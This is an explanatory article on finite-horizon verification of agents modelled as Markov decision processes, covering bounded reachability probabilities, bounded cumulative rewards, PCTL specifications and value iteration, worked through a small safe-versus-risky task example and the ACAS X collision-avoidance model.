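# Verifying AI agents over a finite horizon: bounded reachability and cumulative reward in stochastic environments

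## Agents, policies and random environments

Finite-horizon verification uses mathematics to check how an agent will behave over a fixed number of steps, k, called the horizon. The agent may be a controller that warns pilots of a collision, a robot, or a language model that calls software tools. Such agents act repeatedly in environments that respond partly at random, so verification cannot guarantee a single outcome. It can establish the probability that the agent reaches a good or bad state within k steps (the bounded reachability probability) and the average reward or penalty it accumulates over those steps (the bounded cumulative reward).

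Defining either quantity requires a mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings. Most work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions with random outcomes. The phrase dates back to *A Markovian decision process* (Bellman, 1957), which studied a recurrence that arose from an equipment replacement problem. Researchers now use the model in control theory, operations research, robotics, formal verification and reinforcement learning (training agents by reward).

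### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has a set of states, one of which is the initial state. Each state s has a non-empty set of available actions, and each action a in s has a probability distribution over next states, P(s′ | s, a). In one step, the agent picks an available action and the environment draws the next state from that distribution. A reward structure assigns a number to each state and each action. These "rewards" are often costs, such as energy or time (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011, *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*).

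The distribution depends only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must record everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For example, in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) model ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Each state in their model includes the height difference between the two planes and their two climb rates. It also includes the pilot's current behaviour, because a pilot who already follows an advisory continues to follow it, whereas a new advisory takes effect in any given second with a probability of 1/6 or 1/5. Finally, it includes the advisory from one second ago, because the model penalizes reversing it.

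The boundary between the agent and the environment is also a modelling decision. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so even a robot's own motors are usually outside the agent.

### A task with a safe and a risky method

A small example, adapted from the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues, models an agent carrying out a task, with four states. In Start, the agent does some routine preparation, "go", which takes it to Choose. There it attempts the task by a safe or a risky method. The safe method often achieves nothing and returns the agent to Start, while the risky one leads immediately to Success or Failure. Once the agent reaches either of these states, it stays there at no further cost.

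| State | Action | Next state, with probability | Cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go | Choose 1 | 2 |
| Choose | safe | Success 0.3, Failure 0.1, Start 0.6 | 3 |
| Choose | risky | Success 0.5, Failure 0.5 | 6 |
| Success | stay | Success 1 | 0 |
| Failure | stay | Failure 1 | 0 |

An attempt takes two steps, "go" and then either the safe or the risky method. It costs 5 with the safe method and 8 with the risky one. The risky method is more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the safe method fails outright far less often and usually leaves the agent free to try again. Trying again takes two more steps, which the agent may not have left under a finite horizon.

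### Policies

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action, a choice the MDP leaves open. In its most general form, a policy σ maps each history (the states and actions so far) to a probability distribution over the currently available actions. Other names for a policy are strategy, scheduler and adversary. A policy is deterministic if it always assigns probability 1 to one action, and randomised otherwise.

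A policy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state. The running example has only two deterministic memoryless policies, "always safe" and "always risky", because Choose is the only state with more than one action. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every visit to Choose is also memoryless, but it is randomised.

A step-counting policy depends on the current state and the number of steps left. For example, it might take the safe method when at least three steps are left and the risky one otherwise, because a safe attempt that comes back to Start is useful only if there is time for another "go" and another choice. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs*, use the older name, Markov strategies, for policies whose only memory is a step counter. These strategies count the steps taken, which is equivalent to counting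 the steps left once the horizon is fixed. ACAS X uses a policy of this type. In the version that von Essen and Giannakopoulou analysed, the controller is a look-up table with a separate layer for each of the last 40 seconds before the planes' paths cross, so the same heights and climb rates can lead to different advice at 30 seconds and at 5.

A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. In the running example, the history adds nothing to the current state and step count, because the only way back to Start is a safe attempt. An agent that is in Choose after five steps, for instance, must have made exactly two safe attempts. The tutorial's original version has an extra action, "reset", that leads from Failure back to Start. There the agent can reach Choose after seven steps through either three safe attempts or two failed risky ones, and it must know which occurred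 to follow a rule such as "give up the risky method once it has failed".

A language model can be a memoryless or a history-dependent policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a model as a memoryless policy by prompting it with a description of the current state and turning its answer into an action. An agent that carries its whole conversation forward is history-dependent, unless the modeller includes the conversation in the state.

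For the two quantities considered here, policies that depend only on the current state and the time, possibly choosing actions at random, can match any history-dependent policy. The lecture notes *Markovian Policy* prove that every history-dependent policy has such a counterpart, which gives every combination of state and action the same probability at each time. In state s at time t, the counterpart takes action a with the probability that the original policy would take it there, averaged over all the histories that lead to s at time t. Whole paths may still differ in probability, but the expected total cost is the same because it is a sum of expected one-step costs, each of which depends only on the state and action at that time. The probability of being in a final state such as Success after k steps is also the same.

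With unlimited time, the agent doesn't need the step count either. Forejt and colleagues note that some deterministic memoryless policy always attains the highest probability of ever reaching a target. With a finite horizon, the agent may need the count, because an action that is right with ten steps left can be wrong with only one left.

### The induced Markov chain and the probability of a path

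Fixing a policy turns the agent and its environment into a process that moves from state to state with given probabilities and has no actions left to choose. This process is called the induced Markov chain. If the policy is memoryless, each transition probability in the chain is an average over the actions, weighted by the probability that the policy takes each action. Under the fair-coin policy, the agent moves from Choose to Success with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4, to Failure with probability 0.3 and back to Start with probability 0.3.

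The chain for a memoryless policy has no more states than the MDP. Other policies need larger chains because each state must also include the policy's memory. For a step-counting policy, each state is a pair of an original state and a step count, called a time-augmented state. For an unrestricted history-dependent policy, the tutorial's construction makes every finite history a separate state, so the chain has infinitely many states.

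A path is a sequence of states and actions that can occur with positive probability. The probability of a finite path is a product with two factors per step, one from the policy and one from the environment:

Pr(s₀ a₀ s₁ … sₙ) = ∏ σ(aᵢ | s₀ a₀ … sᵢ) · P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ), for i from 0 to n − 1.

On one path, the agent makes a safe attempt, returns to Start, makes another safe attempt and succeeds. Under the "always safe" policy, the policy's factors are all 1, so the path has probability 1 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.18. Under the fair coin, each of the two choices multiplies this by 0.5, giving 0.045. Under the step-counting policy with a horizon of four, the path cannot occur, because the agent reaches Choose for the second time with one step left and takes the risky method. The path on which the agent makes a safe attempt, returns to Start and then succeeds with the risky method has probability 0.6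 × 0.5 = 0.30 under this policy.

Over a finite horizon one can in principle list every path. "Always safe" allows five paths of four steps:

| What happens in four steps | Probability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt succeeds | 0.30 | 5 |
| First attempt fails | 0.10 | 5 |
| First attempt returns to Start, second succeeds | 0.18 | 10 |
| First attempt returns to Start, second fails | 0.06 | 10 |
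| Both attempts return to Start | 0.36 | 10 |

The probabilities of all paths up to the horizon sum to 1. Because the paths are mutually exclusive, the probability of any event within the horizon is the sum of the probabilities of the paths on which it occurs. Listing every path quickly becomes impractical, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Specifications, verification and testing

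A specification is a requirement with a threshold, which a policy either meets or fails. In the running example, a specification might require the agent to reach Success within four steps with probability at least 0.55, or to spend at most 9 on average in those steps. Verification tools usually take specifications written in a formal language, most often probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The computed probability or average is more informative than the verdict. For example, Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, describes a policy that reaches its goal with probability 0.82, so it meets a threshold of 0.8 and fails one of 0.9.

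Specifications differ from the rewards that developers use to train agents. Gross observes that penalizing collisions only trades them off against progress, so a penalty cannot enforce a limit on their probability. But the right requirement is hard to write down. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck for language-model agents: on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

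Given a model, a policy and a specification, a verifier builds the induced Markov chain and computes the probability or expected cost from it. The computation covers every path, including very rare ones, and is exact up to small numerical errors. A tester instead runs the agent in a simulator or in the world and counts how often it meets the specification. This requires much less knowledge of the system. Black-box statistical model checking, the automated form of such testing, needs only simulation runs and not the system's internal structure, as *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) explains. But the result is an estimate, at best an interval that contains the true value with a stated confidence, say 95%. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found that many tools produce wrong intervals more often than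 the stated confidence allows.

The difference between verification and testing is clearest for rare events. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou calculated the probability that two planes come dangerously close even though the pilot immediately obeys every advisory. From the worst starting position, it was 2.3 in 100 million. A tester simulating that position with an obedient pilot would expect to see one such event in about 43 million runs. The verifiers could also extract the most likely sequence of events behind it, in which the other aircraft climbs faster and then slows its climb at exactly the wrong moment.

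Verification results hold for the model, which may be wrong. The same analysis had to replace continuous heights and climb rates with a grid of points, and the computed probability of a near-collision fell as the grid became finer. A realistic model can also have far too many states to store for exhaustive computation, which Budde and colleagues give as one of the original reasons for sampling runs.

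### What counts as a step

The definition of an MDP does not specify how long a step lasts or how much happens in it. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, steps can be any successive stages of decision, and actions can range from the voltage on a motor to whether to go to graduate school. The modeller chooses what counts as a step, and every horizon is then measured in those steps. In the running example, combining "go" and the method into a single action would turn a requirement to succeed within four steps into one to succeed within two, without changing what the agent does.

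For a controller, the natural time step is one tick of its clock. ACAS X updates its picture of the situation and its advice once a second, so 40 steps are 40 seconds. Language-model agents have no such obvious step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes two common definitions of an action, as either a single token (a word or fragment of a word) or the model's complete response in one turn of its exchange with the environment. Work on training such agents tends to use the larger unit. *Let It Flow* (2025) defines a step as running from one interaction with the environment to the next, typically ending in a tool call, on the grounds that most tokens have no effect outside the model. In *CAPO* (2026), the environment also advances once per complete action, and an action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Tokens therefore affect the probability of a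 path but not its length.

In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, or some 2,000 tokens a turn. A guarantee over 100 steps would therefore cover the whole of an average task if each step is a turn, but only about a twentieth of an average turn if each step is a token.

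## Reaching a set of states within k steps

The bounded reachability probability is the chance that the agent enters a given set of states, the target, at some point in its first k steps. For a policy σ, a starting state s and a target set T, the usual notation is

The probability of reaching T from s within k steps under σ, written Prσ,s(F≤k T), is the total probability, under σ, of the paths s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ … with s₀ = s and sᵢ in T for some i ≤ k.

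The F stands for "future". The step count starts at zero, so an agent that begins in the target has already reached it, even with a horizon of zero.

### Why the first k steps are enough

A path may be infinite, but whether it reaches the target set T within k steps depends only on the states s₀ to sₖ. The possible continuations of a k-step path together have the same probability as the path itself, so a verifier can ignore everything after step k and add up the probabilities of the k-step paths that reach T. Under "always safe", the four-step paths that end in Success have probabilities 0.30 and 0.18, so the probability of succeeding within four steps is 0.48. The paths that end in Failure have a total probability of 0.16. The remaining 0.36 is the probability of the path on which both attempts return to Start.

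Without a horizon, that last path doesn't show whether the agent reaches the target, because it might still succeed on its third attempt or its thirtieth. Whether the agent ever reaches the target is a property of infinite paths, and defining its probability takes more work. Forejt and colleagues construct the event from countably many pieces, each containing all the infinite continuations of one finite path that ends in the target. In general, the event's probability is a limit that no finite list of paths attains.

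Lengthening the horizon never lowers the bounded probability. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, describe a robot on a grid of six squares, where obstacles sometimes divert it. Its best chance of reaching either of two goal squares is 0.8 within one step, 0.96 within two and 0.99 within three. In the running example, the probability of success rises only at every second step, because each attempt takes two steps.

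### Within k steps and at exactly k steps

Being in the target at step k is a different event from reaching it by step k. In the notation of the verification tool PRISM, F<=10 means within ten steps, F=10 means at step ten, and F[10,20] means at some point between steps ten and twenty (PRISM's *The P operator* lists all three). Under "always safe", the agent is certain to visit Choose within three steps, since it is there after one step, but its probability of being in Choose is zero at step two and 0.6 at step three. Confusing the two events can be dangerous, because a drone that is almost certainly outside restricted airspace at step 60 may still have flown through it at step 30.

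For Success, the two probabilities are equal because the agent never leaves that state. The same holds for any target once the verifier changes the model so that every target state leads only back to itself. The probability of being in the target at step k in the changed model equals the probability of reaching it within k steps in the original model. *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018) uses this change in its algorithm. The verifier can then also calculate forwards in time, starting with all the probability on Start and passing it along the transitions one step at a time. After four steps of "always safe", 0.36 is on Start, 0.48 on Success and 0.16 on Failure, as before.

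The probability of first reaching the target at step k is the bounded probability for k minus the bounded probability for k − 1. For Success at step four, this is 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18.

### Avoiding bad states

Many tasks require an agent to reach a goal and avoid certain states on the way. The bounded until property, written A U≤k G, expresses both requirements. A path satisfies it if it reaches a state in G within k steps and every earlier state is in the allowed set A, which typically contains all states except those to avoid. Bounded reachability is the special case in which A contains all states.

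In the running example, requiring the agent to avoid Failure on the way to Success makes no difference, because an agent that has entered Failure can never reach Success. It does make a difference in the tutorial's original version, where a "reset" action leads from Failure back to Start. An agent that always takes the risky method and resets after a failure can fit two attempts into five steps. It reaches Success in that time with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but the probability that it does so without failing first is still 0.5. The first probability is the relevant one if Failure stands for something easily retried, such as a failed software test, and the second is relevant if it stands for something like a vehicle crash.

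Bounded safety drops the goal and keeps only the condition. A path satisfies G≤k safe (G for "globally") if all its states from step zero to step k are safe. Since every path either enters a bad state within k steps or does not,

P(no bad state within k) = 1 − P(bad state within k).

A verifier can therefore use the reachability method to check safety. Under "always safe", the probability of avoiding Failure for four steps is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Requiring this probability to be at least 0.8 is the same as requiring the probability of reaching Failure to be at most 0.2. Maximising the probability of staying safe means minimising the probability of reaching a bad state, so the highest probability of staying safe over all policies is one minus the lowest probability of reaching a bad state.

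The 0.84 includes the 0.36 probability that the agent is still trying when time runs out. Safety requirements alone are easy to meet by doing nothing. If the agent could wait in Start indefinitely, its bounded safety would be 1 and its probability of success 0.

### The backward recursion

The backward recursion computes the probability of reaching the goal from each state with zero steps left, then with one step left, and so on up to k. This avoids listing every path.

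Let xₖ(s) be the probability that an agent in state s with k steps left reaches G, staying in A until it does. Then:

- xₖ(s) = 1 if s is in G, for every k.
- xₖ(s) = 0 if s is in neither G nor A, for every k.
- x₀(s) = 0 for all other states, because no time is left.
- xₖ(s) = Σₐ σ(a | s, k) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · xₖ₋₁(s′) for all other states when k ≥ 1.

The last line separates the next step from the remaining k − 1. The agent picks an action a, and the environment draws the next state s′. By the Markov property, the probability of reaching the target set from s′ does not depend on how the agent got there, so the recursion can use the value already computed for k − 1 steps. The factor σ(a | s, k) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s with k steps left, which is the same for every k if the policy is memoryless. If the policy remembers more than the step count, the verifier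 runs the recursion on the larger induced Markov chain.

In the running example, G contains only Success, whose value is always 1, and the value of Failure is always 0. "Always safe" leaves two equations to compute:

xₖ(Start) = xₖ₋₁(Choose)

xₖ(Choose) = 0.3 + 0.6 · xₖ₋₁(Start)

For "always risky" the second equation is just xₖ(Choose) = 0.5. Starting from zero, the values are as follows.

| Steps left | Always safe, from Start | Always safe, from Choose | Always risky, from Start | Always risky, from Choose |
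|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.588 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The value of 0.48 from Start with four steps left matches the sum over paths.

This example is simple enough for a formula. In 2m steps there is time for m safe attempts. The agent makes its i-th attempt only if all the earlier ones returned it to Start, which has probability 0.6 to the power i − 1, and the attempt then succeeds with probability 0.3. The total is

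0.3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6ᵐ⁻¹) = 0.75 × (1 − 0.6ᵐ).

This gives 0.30, 0.48, 0.588 and 0.692 at horizons of 2, 4, 6 and 10. The probability stays below 0.75 at every horizon, which is the share of successes among the attempts that end the task, 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1). "Always risky" gets only one attempt, so its probability is 0.5 at any horizon of two or more steps. This is higher than the probability for "always safe" at a horizon of four and lower at six.

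Each round of the recursion uses every transition at most once. The running example has eight transitions, so a horizon of 1,000 takes at most 8,000 multiplications. In Katoen's terms, a horizon of n requires n matrix-vector multiplications. The verifier needs to store only two lists of values, for the current and previous rounds. Along the way, it obtains the answer for every other starting state and every shorter horizon.

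To find the best probability that any policy can achieve, the verifier replaces the policy's average over actions with a maximum:

xₖ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · xₖ₋₁(s′).

Replacing the maximum in the recursion with a minimum gives the lowest probability of reaching the target set within k steps. From Start, the maximum probability of reaching Success within four steps is 0.60, which the agent attains by trying the safe method first and the risky one second. The minimum is 0.48.

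### Deadlines in PCTL

Engineers distinguish hard deadlines, which a system must always meet, from soft deadlines, which it must meet with a stated probability. Probabilistic computation tree logic, the PCTL of the previous section, dates from the early 1990s and suits soft deadlines well. It adds time and probability to an older logic, CTL, that describes the branching futures of a system. The original example is a service that, after a request, has at least a 98% probability of being carried out within two seconds. If one step lasts one second, this becomes

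request → P≥0.98 [F≤2 served].

With steps of a tenth of a second, the 2 becomes 20.

PCTL has two kinds of formula. A state formula φ is true or false in a state, and a path formula ψ is true or false of a path. The grammar is short:

φ ::= true | c | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P⋈p [ψ]

ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ

Here c is a label that the modeller attaches to states, such as "success", ⋈ is one of ≤, <, ≥ and >, and p is a number from 0 to 1. X φ means φ holds after the next step, and U without a bound is "until" with no deadline. The other operators are abbreviations. F≤k φ is short for true U≤k φ, and P≥p [G≤k φ] is equivalent to P≤1−p [F≤k ¬φ] by the identity for bounded safety. The earlier requirement that the agent reach Success within four steps with probability at least 0.55 is written P≥0.55 [F≤4 success].

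Because P turns a path formula into a state formula, one requirement can contain another. An example from Forejt and colleagues concerns a system that may break down. Whenever it is not operational, it must with probability 1 reach a state from which it has more than a 0.99 chance of staying operational for 100 time units:

¬oper → P≥1 [F (P>0.99 [G≤100 oper])].

The verifier first finds all states that satisfy the inner requirement about the 100 time units, then treats those states as the target of an ordinary reachability problem.

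PRISM also accepts queries without a threshold, such as P=? [F<=4 "success"], and returns the probability itself. This takes no extra computation, since PRISM has to compute the probability before comparing it with a threshold.

### One policy, some policy or every policy

The original PCTL applied to Markov chains, in which each requirement has a single probability. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, extended the logic to models with unresolved choices, such as MDPs. In these models the probability depends on the policy, so a threshold can mean three different things.

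| Question | Number to compute | Value for Success within 4 steps | At least 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does "always safe" meet the threshold? | Probability in its induced Markov chain | 0.48 | No |
| Does some policy meet it? | Maximum over all policies | 0.60 | Yes |
| Does every policy meet it? | Minimum over all policies | 0.48 | No |

On an MDP, a PCTL formula of the form P⋈p [ψ] is true only if every policy meets the threshold. The verifier therefore compares p with the minimum probability over all policies when the requirement is at least p, and with the maximum when it is at most p.

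This convention makes sense when the open choices are outside the designer's control. Forejt and colleagues list an unknown environment, the order in which parallel components act, and parts of a design that are not yet fixed. A guarantee for every policy then holds however those choices are resolved. But if the choices belong to the agent, the convention is often too strict. The formula P≥0.5 [F≤4 success] is false for the running example because the "always safe" policy succeeds within four steps with probability only 0.48, even though an agent that always uses the risky method would satisfy it.

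In planning, the question is whether some policy meets the threshold. Kwiatkowska and Parker call finding such a policy "strategy synthesis" and note that it requires essentially the same computation as verification. For example, the minimum probability of reaching the target within k steps determines both whether every policy reaches it with probability at least p and whether some policy keeps that probability at or below p. In PCTL, "some policy reaches the target with probability at least p" is written ¬P<p [F≤k target], meaning that not every policy's probability is below p.

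The formulas P≤p [ψ] and ¬P>p [ψ] are equivalent on a Markov chain, but Katoen shows that they differ on an MDP. There, P≤p [ψ] requires every policy to keep the probability of ψ at or below p, while ¬P>p [ψ] requires only one policy to do so. In the running example, the probability of reaching Failure within four steps ranges from 0.16 to 0.5, depending on the policy, so P≤0.2 [F≤4 failure] is false and ¬P>0.2 [F≤4 failure] is true. The second formula is too weak to certify an agent whose policy is unspecified, because it shows only that some policy keeps the probability of failure at or below 0.2.

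For a trained agent, the relevant policy is the one it already has. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the verification tool Storm, defines the probability under a particular policy on the Markov chain which that policy induces. The chain has no choices left open, so there is no need to distinguish between some policy and every policy.

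### Reaching the target with no time limit

Without a horizon, the number of rounds is not fixed in advance. Value iteration repeats the recursion, and the values xₖ(s) rise towards the probability of ever reaching the target, until they are considered close enough. The simplest stopping rule is to halt when no value has changed by more than a small tolerance ε since the previous round.

Forejt and colleagues run this computation on an MDP with the same transition probabilities as the running example to find the highest probability of ever reaching Success. With ε = 0.001, it stops after 23 rounds with a value of 0.74849 for Start. The true value is 0.75, so the error is about 0.0015, larger than the tolerance. The last change was only about 0.0006, but the infinitely many smaller changes that would have followed add up to the full error. However, 0.74849 is, to five decimal places, the highest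 probability of reaching Success within 23 steps.

The error can be much larger. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) presents a small MDP in which probability moves slowly towards the target, so each round changes the values very little. The true maximum was again 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance. A tolerance of one in 100 million brought the result to 0.7497. Since the values approach the truth from below, stopping early understates the probability of reaching the target, which makes the agent look safer than it is if the target is a collision.

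It is less clear how much this matters in practice. According to *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), tools presented such results as definitive because the error had stayed within the tolerance on most case studies up to then. But a user cannot tell from the output whether a new model is one of the exceptions. One can calculate in advance a number of rounds that is always sufficient, but Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, consider it far too pessimistic for most models.

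Interval iteration solves the problem by computing an upper bound as well. Under "always safe", the agent has succeeded with probability 0.692 after ten steps and is still trying with probability 0.078. If every undecided path eventually succeeded, the total would be 0.769, so the true value lies between 0.692 and 0.769. The tool continues until the gap is small enough. It first has to find and merge groups of states in which the agent could circulate forever, because otherwise the upper bound might never come down. Interval iteration can also be slow, and needed roughly 300,000 rounds on Quatmann and Katoen's small MDP.

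Quatmann and Katoen's own method uses the paths that have already ended to bound the probability that the undecided paths will reach the target. For each undecided state, it divides the probability of reaching the target within k steps by the probability that the outcome is settled within k steps. The smallest and largest of these ratios are the bounds. Under "always safe", the ratio after two steps is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 from both Start and Choose, so the bounds coincide and the method finds the exact answer after two rounds. Most models are less regular, but on many of their benchmarks the method still needed significantly fewer rounds than interval iteration.

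A bounded requirement needs no stopping rule, because the horizon fixes the number of rounds. After k rounds, the only error left is rounding. Computers usually store numbers such as 0.3 and 0.6 in binary, which cannot represent them exactly, and the small errors carry through the calculation. They can change the verdict only when the probability is at or very near the threshold, for example if the specification required a probability of at least 0.48 from "always safe" within four steps. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) treats the unbounded case, in which the tool has a lower and an upper bound and should report "unknown" if they do not show whether the probability meets the threshold. For a small bounded problem, a verifier can calculate in fractions instead. In this example, the probability is exactly 12/25, so "always safe" meets the requirement.

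## Reward and cost accumulated within k steps

In the running example, a run that succeeds at the first safe attempt costs 5, and one that succeeds at the second costs 10. Both count as success within four steps, so the bounded reachability probability does not distinguish between them. The bounded cumulative reward takes these costs into account by averaging, over all paths, the total reward or cost accumulated in the first k steps. A model can have several reward structures, such as one for time and one for failures, and each query then names the one it refers to, as PRISM's *Costs and rewards* explains.

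For a policy σ and a starting state s, the definition is

Eσ,s(C≤k) = the expected value, under σ, of Σ [r(sᵢ) + r(sᵢ, aᵢ)], for i from 0 to k − 1.

Here r(sᵢ) is the reward for being in a state and r(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the reward for the action taken there. The sum has one term per step, so it excludes the reward for being in sₖ, the state reached after k steps. The running example has both state and action costs. Forejt and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to being in Start and 1 to "go", then 2 to being in Choose and either 1 to the safe method or 4 to the risky one. After one step the agent is in Choose and has accumulated a cost of 2. Including the state cost of Choose would wrongly give 4.

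### The recursion for costs

The backward recursion of the previous section needs only small changes. Let cₖ(s) be the expected cost from state s with k steps left, and let r(s, a) now stand for the whole cost of a step. Then:

- c₀(s) = 0 for every state.
- cₖ(s) = Σₐ σ(a | s, k) · [r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · cₖ₋₁(s′)] when k ≥ 1.

The agent pays for the current step and then faces the expected cost of the remaining k − 1 steps. Success and Failure cost nothing, so "always safe" leaves two equations:

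cₖ(Start) = 2 + cₖ₋₁(Choose)

cₖ(Choose) = 3 + 0.6 · cₖ₋₁(Start)

| Steps left | Always safe, from Start | Always safe, from Choose | Always risky, from Start | Always risky, from Choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.72 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 8.23 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 11.53 | 9.68 | 8 | 6 |

Each safe attempt costs 5, and the agent makes its i-th attempt with probability 0.6 to the power i − 1. Over 2m steps the expected cost is therefore

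5 × (1 + 0.6 + … + 0.6ᵐ⁻¹) = 12.5 × (1 − 0.6ᵐ),

which gives 12.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 11.53, over ten steps. "Always risky" costs 8 at any horizon of two or more steps.

Over two steps, the safe policy has a lower cost than the risky one, 5 compared with 8. But this excludes any later costs, and there is a 0.6 probability that the agent is back in Start after two steps with the task unfinished. The two policies have equal costs over four steps, and the risky one has the lower cost over longer horizons.

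### Success and cost together

As with probabilities, taking the minimum or maximum over actions gives the lowest or highest expected cost of any policy. Over four steps, these are 8 and 9.8. The earlier requirement that the expected cost over four steps be at most 9 is written R≤9 [C≤4] in PRISM, where R stands for expected reward. This formula is false for the MDP as a whole because one policy exceeds the limit.

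The policy that exceeds it is also the one most likely to succeed. The first section's other requirement was a success probability of at least 0.55 within four steps, and no deterministic policy meets both:

| Policy | Success within 4 steps | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.48 | 8 |
| Always risky | 0.50 | 8 |
| Safe first, then risky | 0.60 | 9.8 |
| Fair coin at the first choice, then risky | 0.55 | 8.9 |

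The randomised policy in the last row meets both requirements. Checking each requirement separately would not show this, because a different policy might meet each one. A multi-objective query checks whether a single policy meets all the thresholds, and Storm's *Properties* describes how to write one. A query can also optimise one quantity while keeping thresholds on the others. Volk and colleagues use this form to find how long a board game can last on average if the players must still win with probability at least 0.6.

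### Reachability as a reward

Bounded reachability is itself a bounded cumulative reward. Suppose the agent receives 1 when it first enters the target and nothing otherwise. Its total is then 1 on paths that reach the target within k steps and 0 on all others, so the expected total is the probability of reaching it. Under "always safe", each attempt earns 0.3 on average, and the recursion for the expected total from Choose is

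xₖ(Choose) = 0.3 + 0.6 · xₖ₋₁(Start),

exactly the equation that the previous section used for the probability of success.

The reward has to be attached to the step that enters the target. If it were attached to the target state, an agent arriving at step k would receive nothing, because the sum stops at step k − 1. An agent that starts in the target needs separate treatment, since its probability of reaching the target is 1 even though no step earns the reward.

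The restriction to the first entry also matters. In the tutorial's original version, with its "reset" action, an agent that always takes the risky method fails at its first attempt with probability 0.5 and fails a second time within five steps with probability 0.25. Counting 1 for every entry to Failure therefore gives an expected total of 0.75 failures, whereas the probability of at least one failure is 0.5. The expected number is never below the probability, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability of any failure, though often too strictly.

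### Other ways to total the reward

PRISM's *Reward-based properties* lists several operators that are easy to confuse with C≤k. For the running example they give quite different values:

| Query | Meaning | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| C<=10 | Cost of the first ten steps | 11.53 | 8 |
| I=10 | State cost at step ten alone | 0.078 | 0 |
| F "finished" | Cost until Success or Failure | 12.5 | 8 |
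| F "success" | Cost until Success | Infinite | Infinite |
| C | Cost over the whole infinite path | 12.5 | 8 |
| C{discount=0.9}<=10 | Cost of the first ten steps, weighted towards the earliest | 8.90 | 7.40 |

The instantaneous reward, I=k, counts only the state reward at step k, ignoring action rewards and everything earlier. It suits quantities that have a level at each moment, such as the length of a queue after 200 steps. Under "always safe", the agent is in Start after ten steps with probability 0.6⁵, about 0.078, and the tutorial gives Start a cost of 1. The recursion for I=k starts from the state rewards instead of zero and adds no further rewards at each iteration.

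The operator F adds up reward until the agent reaches a target, however long that takes. If there is any chance that the agent never reaches it, PRISM returns infinity. The PRISM FAQ calls this a design choice, because a path that never reaches its goal will often accumulate reward for ever. That is true when the reward is elapsed time, but in the running example a failed agent incurs no further cost, and the expected cost of reaching Success is still infinite under both policies. Adding Failure to the target makes the answer finite. Forejt and colleagues calculate the minimum expected cost of reaching either final state as 8, the cost of the risky method.

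When the policy is not fixed, the convention makes the minimum cost infinite only if every policy might miss the target, but it makes the maximum cost infinite if at least one policy might miss it.

Total reward, written C with no bound, accumulates over the entire run rather than stopping at a target. It is finite here because every run almost surely ends in a state that adds nothing to the total. If a failed robot kept drawing one unit of power per step, its expected total would be infinite, but the total over its first ten steps would still be finite.

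### Discounting compared with a horizon

A discounted sum multiplies the reward of step i by dⁱ, where steps are numbered from zero and the discount factor d is below 1. With d = 0.9, a cost of 10 counts as 9 at step 1 and as about 3.5 at step 10. Reinforcement learning has traditionally used discounted sums, and *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) describes the interest in undiscounted finite horizons as more recent.

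Verification tools added support for discounted rewards late. Susu (2010) asked for discounting in *Discounted rewards and infinite time horizon in PRISM*, and the developer Dave Parker replied that PRISM did not have it for Markov chains or MDPs. Storm (2025) announced discounting with version 1.11. PRISM (2026) lists it as an addition in version 4.11, released in October.

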